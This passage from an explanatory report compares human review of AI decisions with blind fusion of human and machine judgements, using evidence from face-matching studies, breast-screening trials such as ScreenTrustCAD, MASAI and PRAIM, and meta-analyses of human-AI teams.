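The fusion studies included trained examiners, used older algorithms and reported AUC. The review studies recruited online volunteers or other members of the public, mostly had them work with far better real or simulated systems, and usually reported the percentage of correct answers. Any of these differences could affect how fusion and review compare.

The Expertise in Facial Comparison Test is the closest to a common test of the two arrangements. With a threshold midway between the scores for matching and non-matching pairs, the algorithm's AUC of 0.947 corresponds to about 87% correct, and the average AUC of 0.962 after fusion to about 90%. Carragher and Hancock tested reviewers on pairs from the same test, and they reached 83.5% and 86.6% with the help of a system that was right 97.6% of the time. Averaging a weaker algorithm's scores with those of people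 who haven't seen them therefore seems to be more accurate than having people review a stronger algorithm's decisions. But more than a third of the people in the fusion study were examiners, so they may have been better at the task than the reviewers were.

The fusion formulas give a rough idea of how accurate the volunteers' judgments would have been if averaged with the system's scores. With a d′ of 1.67 for the person and 3.96 for the system, a plain average of graded scores would be right on 97.7% of pairs if their errors were independent and on 95.4% if the errors had a correlation of 0.4. Both figures are far above the 83.5% the volunteers reached as reviewers, but neither is a real improvement on the system alone. The errors are probably correlated to some degree. Mueller and colleagues found that their system's scores correlated with people's average ratings at about 0.5 among same-person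 pairs and 0.3 to 0.4 among the 16 different-person pairs. A single officer's ratings would correlate less because they are noisier than an average.

None of these studies reports results for both fusion and review with the same people, pairs and system. Hua and colleagues collected nearly everything needed for that comparison, because their participants rated their confidence before seeing the system's answer. First answers marked "definitely" were right 73.9% of the time, or odds of 2.8 to 1. The system's labels were right at odds of 12 to 1. A rule that weighted the two by their past accuracy would therefore always choose the system's answer when they disagreed, and would score 92.3%, compared with 78.9% for the reviewers.

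That 13-point advantage comes entirely from ignoring the people's judgements. It is good evidence that reviewers give an accurate system too little weight, but it doesn't show that combining their blind judgements with such a system's improves accuracy. A rule with separate weights for each person might give some weight to a few of them. The first answers were also not perfectly blind, since participants had already seen the system's verdicts on earlier pairs.

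The evidence that human judgement adds something comes from examiners and from algorithms of 2017 or earlier. To find out whether it still does, researchers would have to test skilled people on the pairs that current software gets wrong. Barragan and colleagues expect two kinds of error. When software mistakes one person for another, the two probably look alike to people as well, so an officer is unlikely to notice. When software fails to recognise an honest traveller, the cause may be a mask, an injury or a poor photograph, which an officer can often see. If this is right, officers would be more useful for clearing travellers the software has wrongly flagged than for catching the impostors it misses.

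## What has breast screening shown about both arrangements?

Researchers have tried both arrangements on real breast screening decisions about hundreds of thousands of women. Radiologists examine mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from women without symptoms and decide whom to *recall* for further tests. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so even large trials depend on a few hundred diagnoses.

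### Two readers and a panel

Many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at a Stockholm hospital where neither radiologist sees the other's reading. If both find nothing, the woman gets the all-clear. If either finds something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. Elsewhere a single person settles disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish programme where the most experienced radiologist sees both readings and decides. This final step, whether done by discussion or by one person, is called consensus or *arbitration*.

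Double reading therefore uses fusion and then sequential review. The "either says yes" rule combines the two blind readings, and arbitrators who can see those readings then review the flagged cases. In an Irish programme described by Health Imaging, radiologists discussed more than 2,500 women with conflicting readings and decided that 60% needed no further assessment. Only eight cancers were later found among the women they had cleared over five years.

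AI can enter this process at several points:

| Use of AI | What the radiologist sees before judging | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on suspicious areas | The images, with the marks at once or soon after | Machine-first or human-first review |
| Independent second reader | The images only | Fusion, then review by the arbitrators |
| Sorting scans by risk | The images, sometimes with the risk score | Triage |
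| Alert after a normal reading | The images only, until the reader has called them normal | Human-first review in one direction |

The alert is an unusual kind of review because it can only change a reading from "normal" to "suspicious". It can add hits and false alarms, but it can't remove a false alarm the reader has already raised.

### Lessons from computer-aided detection

Breast screening first used programs that marked mammograms for radiologists to review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial program for this *computer-aided detection* (CAD) in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used CAD for about 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. But large studies of screening records found no significant gain in accuracy from CAD. The programs placed one or two false marks on the average case, so a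 radiologist would see hundreds of false marks for every cancer.

In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), and on average CAD made no significant difference. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) examined what happened when the program failed. Twenty of the trial's readers judged 60 new cases with CAD, including 30 cancers. The program had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking the wrong place on the other 11. Nineteen other readers judged the same cases without CAD.

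| Cases | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers without marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The readers with CAD seem to have taken the absence of marks as a sign that a case was normal. By these figures, their criterion on unmarked cases was about half a standard deviation higher than that of the readers without CAD, and their d′ was 0.75, compared with 1.08 for the readers without CAD. The contingent criterion model predicts the higher criterion but not the lower d′. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too early, while others saw an abnormality and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

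Some of that trust was reasonable, because in each set of the original trial only one or two unmarked cases were cancers, compared with six to 11 that were normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers. The readers with and without CAD were also different people who had not been randomly assigned, and 12 of the 20 with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The CAD group caught fewer cancers even where the marks were correct, so its readers may have been generally more reluctant to recall women.

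In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which the same people had read every case with and without CAD. They measured each reader's ability as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate when reading without CAD. For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised the hit rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.7 more cancers per reader. For the six best readers, it lowered the hit rate on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 2.2 fewer cancers per reader.

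The estimated loss among the best readers is less certain than it appears, because it is based on about 90 pairs of readings and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results. They also selected the six by their scores without CAD, so some had probably been lucky in that session and would have done worse in another one anyway. Without CAD, the six caught 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%. If that lead had been pure luck, the six would have dropped about 11 percentage points in a second reading even without any CAD marks. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered much, because readers' ability scores had no significant correlation with their hit rates.

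The paper's result on the program itself is more reliable. CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Because its errors were correlated with the readers' errors, it gave them little help with the cancers they were most likely to miss.

### AI as an independent reader

Dembrower and colleagues' trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came close to testing fusion in a working clinic. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined. Because all three read every woman's mammogram, the researchers could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion.

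| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Screening with AI in place of the second radiologist found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls. The change gained 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and lost eight that only the second radiologist flagged. This fits the idea that a person's errors overlap less with a machine's than with another person's. The results also depend on the AI's threshold, because a lower one would have flagged more cancers and more healthy women.

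The researchers had set that threshold on older mammograms so that a radiologist and the AI together would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. This meant choosing it for the pair's joint performance, as Sorkin and Woods's work on alarms recommends. The size of the gain partly reflects this choice, so it is a poor measure of how much fusion could achieve.

For every 100,000 women, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. Using AI alone for the initial reading would save all 200,000 readings and, on these figures, almost halve the recalls. The actual reduction in recalls would probably be smaller, because for 1,898 of the 3,162 women whom the AI flagged, the people in the discussion knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. Without those readings, a clinic would have less reason to dismiss the AI's flags.

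### How arbitrators treated the AI's flags

The consensus discussions recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* (2025) gives results from a follow-up analysis of 54,991 women in the trial. The last column below is the product of the article's two percentages.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancer found among all those flagged |
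|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

Women flagged only by the AI were diagnosed with cancer about twice as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, but the arbitrators recalled them only a third as often. Women flagged by the AI and one radiologist had cancer about seven times as often as women flagged by both radiologists, but the arbitrators recalled them less often. A rule fitted to these outcomes would give the AI's flag much more weight than the arbitrators did.

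Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators were "nudged" towards dismissing AI-only flags because two radiologists had found nothing. The AI may have been right about some of the women they did not recall, in which case the trial understates what the AI can do. Another explanation they offer is that these mammograms contained signs that are hard for a radiologist to see. Arbitrators who can't see a sign can't judge it for themselves, so the AI's flag is their only evidence of it.

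The high share of cancers among recalled women doesn't prove that the arbitrators were too strict. If most AI-only flags were obvious false alarms and a few were obvious cancers, arbitrators who applied one standard to everybody would recall few of these women and find cancer in many of those they recalled. To settle this, researchers need to know how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer, and they plan to count them once enough time has passed.

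### Triage and marks in a randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the strongest evidence that adding AI can improve a screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial combined triage with review.

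*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that with AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found without it, and did 44% less reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

Some of the extra cancers a screening programme finds might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't always mean missing fewer dangerous ones. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund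 University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The 95% confidence interval for the relative difference runs from a 35% reduction with AI to an 18% increase. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, was 73.8% in the control group and 80.5% in the AI group, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the AI group did more than lower its criterion. However, the hit rate here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers would also raise it. If the AI group had found 5.0 cancers per 1,000, like the control group, and had kept its own interval cancers, its hit rate would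 have been about 76%. Fewer interval cancers therefore account for roughly a third of the improvement, and extra cancers found at screening account for the rest.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the difference may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening. Many of the extra cancers seem to have mattered, since most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The hit rate also rose for invasive cancer but not for *in situ* cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so.

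### An alert after a normal reading

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a different combination at 12 German sites in a study called PRAIM. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

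The study covered 461,818 women, and 260,739 of them had their mammograms read by at least one radiologist who used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest. Before adjustment, the figures per 1,000 were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers, and 44.5 and 38.4 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists had read each mammogram and whether it had a "normal" tag. When they ran the same analysis with a made-up intervention that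 should have had no effect, they found almost none. That is reassuring, but a randomised trial could rule out other differences between the groups more firmly.

The counts of alerts are easier to interpret. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The radiologists changed their minds far more often than the human-first group in the dog X-ray experiment, perhaps because the alerts covered only the most suspicious cases and required an answer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

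Eisemann and colleagues write that the "normal" tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. In the AI group, radiologists still recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. If the radiologists had always deferred to the tag, they would have spared 1,885 women without cancer a recall and missed 20 of 1,679 cancers.

The study didn't measure how much work the AI saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 on the others, but tagged mammograms are probably quicker to read even without a tag. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the amount of reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have dropped to 32.6 per 1,000, with almost the same number of cancers found.

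### Why an alert is worth less when cancer is rare

Laboratory tests often include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, which makes alerts look more reliable than they are in practice. Suppose a radiologist catches 75% of cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women, and software with the d′ of 3 from the running example checks every mammogram she calls normal. If the two make independent errors, the software alerts her to 93.3% of the cancers she missed and 6.7% of the healthy women she cleared.

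| Per 10,000 women | Test set, half with cancer | Screening, 6 in 1,000 with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers she misses | 1,250 | 15 |
| Healthy women she clears | 4,800 | about 9,540 |
| Correct alerts | about 1,170 | 14 |
| False alerts | about 320 | about 640 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 78% | 2% |

The radiologist's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the software's. In the test set she should accept most alerts, while in the clinic she would have to recheck about 47 mammograms to find one cancer. If she rejects most alerts there, she may be giving them the right weight.

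A stricter threshold makes each alert more likely to be correct. If the software flags only 1% of healthy women, its hit rate falls to 75%. In the clinic it gives 11 correct alerts and about 95 false ones, so roughly one in ten is correct. In PRAIM, 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis. The benefit would be smaller than in the example if the software tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologist, as CAD did.

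Readers also need to learn how reliable alerts are in practice. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a training course that gradually reduced the share of cancers in its practice sets from 25% to 5%, so that readers would learn to dismiss the software's marks. Even 5% is about ten times the share of women diagnosed with cancer in ScreenTrustCAD.

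### What the trials say about review and fusion

The three main studies compared AI with double reading as follows.

| | ScreenTrustCAD (one radiologist and AI) | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 4.7 and 4.5 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled, with and without AI | 2.8% and 2.9% | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.7% and 3.8% |
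| Radiologists' reading | 50% fewer first readings, 21% more cases for discussion | 44% less | Saving not measured |

MASAI and PRAIM had larger gains than ScreenTrustCAD, but the studies used different software, thresholds and groups of women, so the difference doesn't show that review beats fusion. MASAI also changed the number of readers, told them which cases were risky and showed them marks, all at once. Randomisation shows that this package works, but not whether the marks helped, did nothing or did some harm that the triage made up for. A trial could find out by using the same triage in two groups and showing readers the marks in only one.

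ScreenTrustCAD kept the first readings independent, but its results still depended on review. Recalling every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI would have meant recalling 8.9% of women. Participants in the consensus discussion rejected more than two-thirds of those flags, which reduced the recall rate to 2.8%. The trial therefore tested how people review an independent score as much as what that score adds. The AI's scores were also available in the discussions for cases that only radiologists had flagged, so the two-radiologist combination was not quite ordinary double reading.

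However, the trial recorded two blind human readings and a graded AI score for nearly every woman. Once the interval cancers are known, researchers could fit a weighted rule combining them on some of the women and test it on the rest. If the rule recalled as many women as the arbitrators did, researchers could directly compare how many cancers each caught. The comparison would mainly miss slow-growing cancers in women whom neither the rule nor the arbitrators recalled, because nobody would have tested those women.

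## Which arrangement is more accurate on the same cases?

Researchers have tested both human review and combining human and machine scores in face matching and breast screening, but with different people, software or cases. A fair comparison gives both arrangements the same cases and the same machine, which few experiments do. Most only compare people using an AI with similar people working alone, or with the same AI working alone.

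### People with AI compared with people or AI alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures of performance, they expressed every difference in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the better of two measured scores afterwards favours the one that was raised by chance. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the result is almost entirely about human review.

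In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The type of task also mattered. Compared with the better of the two working alone, combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse on tasks with a fixed set of answers and 0.19 better on tasks such as writing, although that gain could be due to chance.

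Part of this reversal needs no special explanation. A reviewer who mostly keeps her own answer stays close to her unaided accuracy, which is a good place to be only if she is the better judge. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason, that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues:

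| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If human and machine errors were independent, the formula for review supports their suggestion. On the hotel reviews, it gives 69% accuracy for people who adopted 78% of the AI answers that contradicted their own, whether those answers were right or wrong. On the birds, adopting answers this indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy below 81%. To reach 90%, people must have adopted at least 65% of the contradicting answers that were right and at most 22% of those that were wrong.

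Newer software has not removed the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, which might have been the start of an improvement. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then examined experiments with generative AI and found that people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, though 0.53 better than people alone. Their analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

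Combinations did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is a correlation. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind. An organisation also can't always divide a task in this way. For example, there is no obvious way to split up deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better than the human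 or the AI alone, whichever was better, although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it did 0.31 standard deviations worse. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback is not enough by itself, since participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments got it after every picture and still did worse than their aid.

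If human review of an algorithm's decisions is less accurate than the better of the human or the algorithm working alone, the reviewers are wasting some of the available information, but a rule that combines human and machine scores might waste as much or more.

### Review and the hybrid confirmation tree on ten datasets

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues made that comparison for the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. They used ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they simulated the tree by combining the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who saw the AI's answer on the same cases.

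The tree was ahead in all ten datasets, by between about a quarter of a point and 6.6 percentage points.

| Dataset | When reviewers had judged the case without AI | Tree's lead in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Never | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Rearrest | Just before | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | Just before | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
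| Deepfake videos | Just before | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | In an earlier round | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| News headlines | Never | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | In an earlier round | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Never | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | In an earlier round | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Never | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

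Four of the ten intervals include zero, so the consistent direction of the results is more convincing than most of the individual results. The paper's pooled estimate is 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases come from the rearrest data, where the lead was large. The average lead is 3.4 points if every dataset counts equally.

Four of the datasets also had groups who received explanations, 16 in all. The tree was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. However, three of the 11 saw highlighted words or similar examples but never the AI's answer, so they were hardly reviewing its decisions. The three groups that beat the tree were all from the fake hotel reviews dataset, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People that close to guessing add little as tie-breakers, and the people who saw the AI's answer with a statement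 of its accuracy beat the tree by 6 points.

### Why the tie-breaker did better

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues counted how each arrangement resolved these disagreements:

| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Reviewer ends up right | 34% | 80% |
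| Tie-breaker is right | 71% | 47% |

Reviewers usually kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right, and the AI was right more often. In 100 cases, the tree gains about 7.8 right answers in the first column and loses 4.3 in the second, a net gain of 3.5.

Suppose people in one office are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 720, only the person in 80, and only the AI in 180. We can apply the earlier accuracy formulas to these cases. A tie-breaker who is right 80% of the time picks the correct answer in 64 of the 80 and 144 of the 180, for a total of 928 correct. A reviewer with the observed rates also keeps the correct answer in 64 of the 80 but adopts the AI's in only 61 of the 180, for a total of 845, fewer than the 900 the AI gets right alone.

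The formulas are identical if *r* = *h* and *w* = 1 − *h*, so the tie-breaker in this example is equivalent to a reviewer who adopts 80% of correct advice and only 20% of wrong advice. That reviewer would need a good sense of when the AI is right, whereas the tie-breaker only needs to be good at the task. She never sees the AI's answer, but her own accuracy makes her more likely to agree with it when it is right.

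That argument requires the tie-breaker's errors to be independent of the AI's, but they weren't. If they had been, tie-breakers would have been right equally often whether the AI or the first person got the case wrong. The actual tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. They were the same people in both situations, so the cases must have differed. The AI tended to fail on cases that people also found hard, and on those the tie-breakers did slightly worse than chance. Substituting 71% and 47% into the example reduces the tree's total from 928 to 885, which is 40 more than the reviewer gets but 15 fewer than the AI gets alone.

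Berger and colleagues give two reasons for the reviewers' poor results: they couldn't tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough, and they took too little of it. The average rates suggest it was mainly the second. If adopting correct advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm, reviewers had a d′ of 0.43. Tie-breakers did hardly any better, with a d′ of 0.48, but they sided with the AI more than twice as often, in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.43 who adopted 71% of correct advice would adopt 55% of wrong advice and come within a fraction of a point of the tree's accuracy, without needing a second person.

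On these averages, following the AI in every disagreement would do as well as the tree. Either approach would get 21 disagreements right per 100 cases. So the tree's lead over review is not evidence that the tree improves on the AI.

Under independence, the tree can improve on the AI more often than one might expect. It departs from the AI's answer only when both people oppose it. With *h* for a person's accuracy and *m* for the AI's, it therefore does better than the AI if:

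*h*²(1 − *m*) > (1 − *h*)²*m*

The left side is the chance that two people correctly outvote the AI, and the right side is the chance that they wrongly outvote it. If people are right 80% of the time, they improve on any AI that is right less than 94% of the time. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets, including geopolitical forecasts and skin cancer images, but it was less accurate than the machine on all six, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than people. The rule was, however, more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and required 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. That makes it attractive to a hospital that already pays several doctors to judge each case.

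### Is the comparison fair to review?

The tree uses more human labour than review does. It consults a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while a reviewer works alone. (One passage of *Beyond AI advice* gives the lower figure as 22%, but another gives 20% for the colonoscopy experts.) Nobody tested how accurate review would be with the same extra labour, for example if a second reviewer saw the cases where the first one overrode the AI.

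The second person also explains part of the benefit to weak judges. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without AI, the tree's lead over review was 8.0 points for the least accurate third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate. In the tree, many of a weak judge's cases go to a second person who is better on average. For these judges, the tree did slightly worse than review when the second person was also weak, but led by 17 points when the second person was strong. An office could therefore reserve its best people for the disagreements.

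The reviewers may also have been unusually stubborn. In three datasets, they had recorded their own answer moments before seeing the AI's, and the tree led by an average of 5.0 points. In the other seven, where the AI's answer was visible from the start of the final judgement, the tree led by 2.7. The subjects differ too, but the gap fits the finding that people who answer first tend to defend their answers. Four datasets had no earlier judgement by the same people, so the researchers couldn't observe anyone changing their mind and had to infer the 34% and 80% from differences between groups.

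No office used the tree in this work. The computer built it from judgements by people who each believed theirs was the only answer. In real use, first judges might take less care, and knowing who had disagreed might sway the tie-breakers, as it may have swayed the arbitrators in the Stockholm trial.

The analysis also left out fusion's strongest form, a weighted average of scores. People gave graded answers in at least three of the datasets (rearrest, deepfakes and the smaller skin cancer set), but the researchers reduced them to yes or no. In the running example, if errors are independent, the tree is right in 95.7% of cases, while a plain average is right in 96.1% and doesn't need a second officer. Testing the average on the same data would show whether the tree's advantage comes from blind judgement or just from an extra person.

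### Mixed groups of doctors and language models

Weighted fusion has done well on harder questions, where the answer could be any of thousands of diseases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. No person or model saw another's list.

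A computer first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third place and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight for the doctor or model that made the list. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

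Adding a single doctor improved every model, the worst one most and the best one least, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding a model also improved groups of doctors, and mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models.

Doctors could help because they failed on different cases than the models did. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor had it in 30% to 38% of those. Models also shared wrong answers with one another more often than with doctors. The open-ended format helps too, because two judges who are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no question, but their wrong answers scatter when thousands are possible. A diagnosis that appears on two lists is therefore likely to be right.

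This is good evidence that fusion is more accurate than doctors or models alone, but it doesn't compare fusion with review, because the doctors never reviewed the models' answers. The platform chose cases partly for their educational value, and the average doctor's list lacked the correct diagnosis in 49% of them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and doctors have less to add to stronger ones. Zöller and colleagues suggest showing the combined list to the doctor responsible for the patient, which would make fusion the first stage of a review. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues saw something similar, an AI-written summary of where their assessment and the AI's agreed and disagreed, but they did no better than the AI alone.

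### The case for letting a person decide last

The best argument for a human final decision is that people sometimes have information the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Campagner and colleagues include such "broken leg" cases in their formal account of when a human and an AI together can outperform either alone. A passport officer might know that a traveller has had facial surgery, but in the tree she could be outvoted by the software and a colleague who doesn't know.

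But letting a reviewer override a yes-or-no answer raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example with a person at 80% and an AI at 90%, the reviewer overrides the AI 183 times in 1,000 cases and is right 64 times, or 35%. This share could be higher if the reviewer knows facts that the machine lacks, but usually not if both are judging the same photograph.

If missing an impostor is ten times as bad as stopping an honest traveller, an officer should stop someone the software has cleared whenever the chance of an impostor is above one in 11. Most of those overrides will be wrong, but they will still be worthwhile. Fusion can also account for this difference in harm, because an agency can lower the threshold on the combined score. The tree can be adjusted too. Berger and colleagues explain in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that if the machine is set to always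 return yes, one human yes is enough, and if it is set to always return no, two are needed. But a threshold weighs the two errors the same way for every traveller, and only a person can notice that a delay would make a particular traveller miss a funeral.

Conditions may also change after an agency has tested its system. Suppose the AI's accuracy in the example falls from 90% to 60%, and reviewers who disagree with it still switch to its answer 34% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. They would be right in 77.7% of cases. The tree's result depends on why the AI got worse. If poor lighting confuses both people and software, and tie-breakers are still right 71% of the time when the AI is right and 47% when it is wrong, the tree's accuracy falls to 71.6%, below that of review. If only the software has failed and its errors are independent of people's, the tree is right in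 83.2% of cases. Reviewers' reluctance to adopt the AI's answers therefore lowers accuracy when the AI is good, but gives some protection against failures that affect both people and software.

The little evidence on unfamiliar cases is discouraging. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which, across three tasks, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. In their clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are. Reviewers who have stopped can't be relied on to catch its errors on unfamiliar cases.

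Courts can hold an expert accountable but not an algorithm, which is a reason for human review apart from accuracy. People may also be entitled to a decision that considers their circumstances, even if it is no more accurate.

### Green's objection

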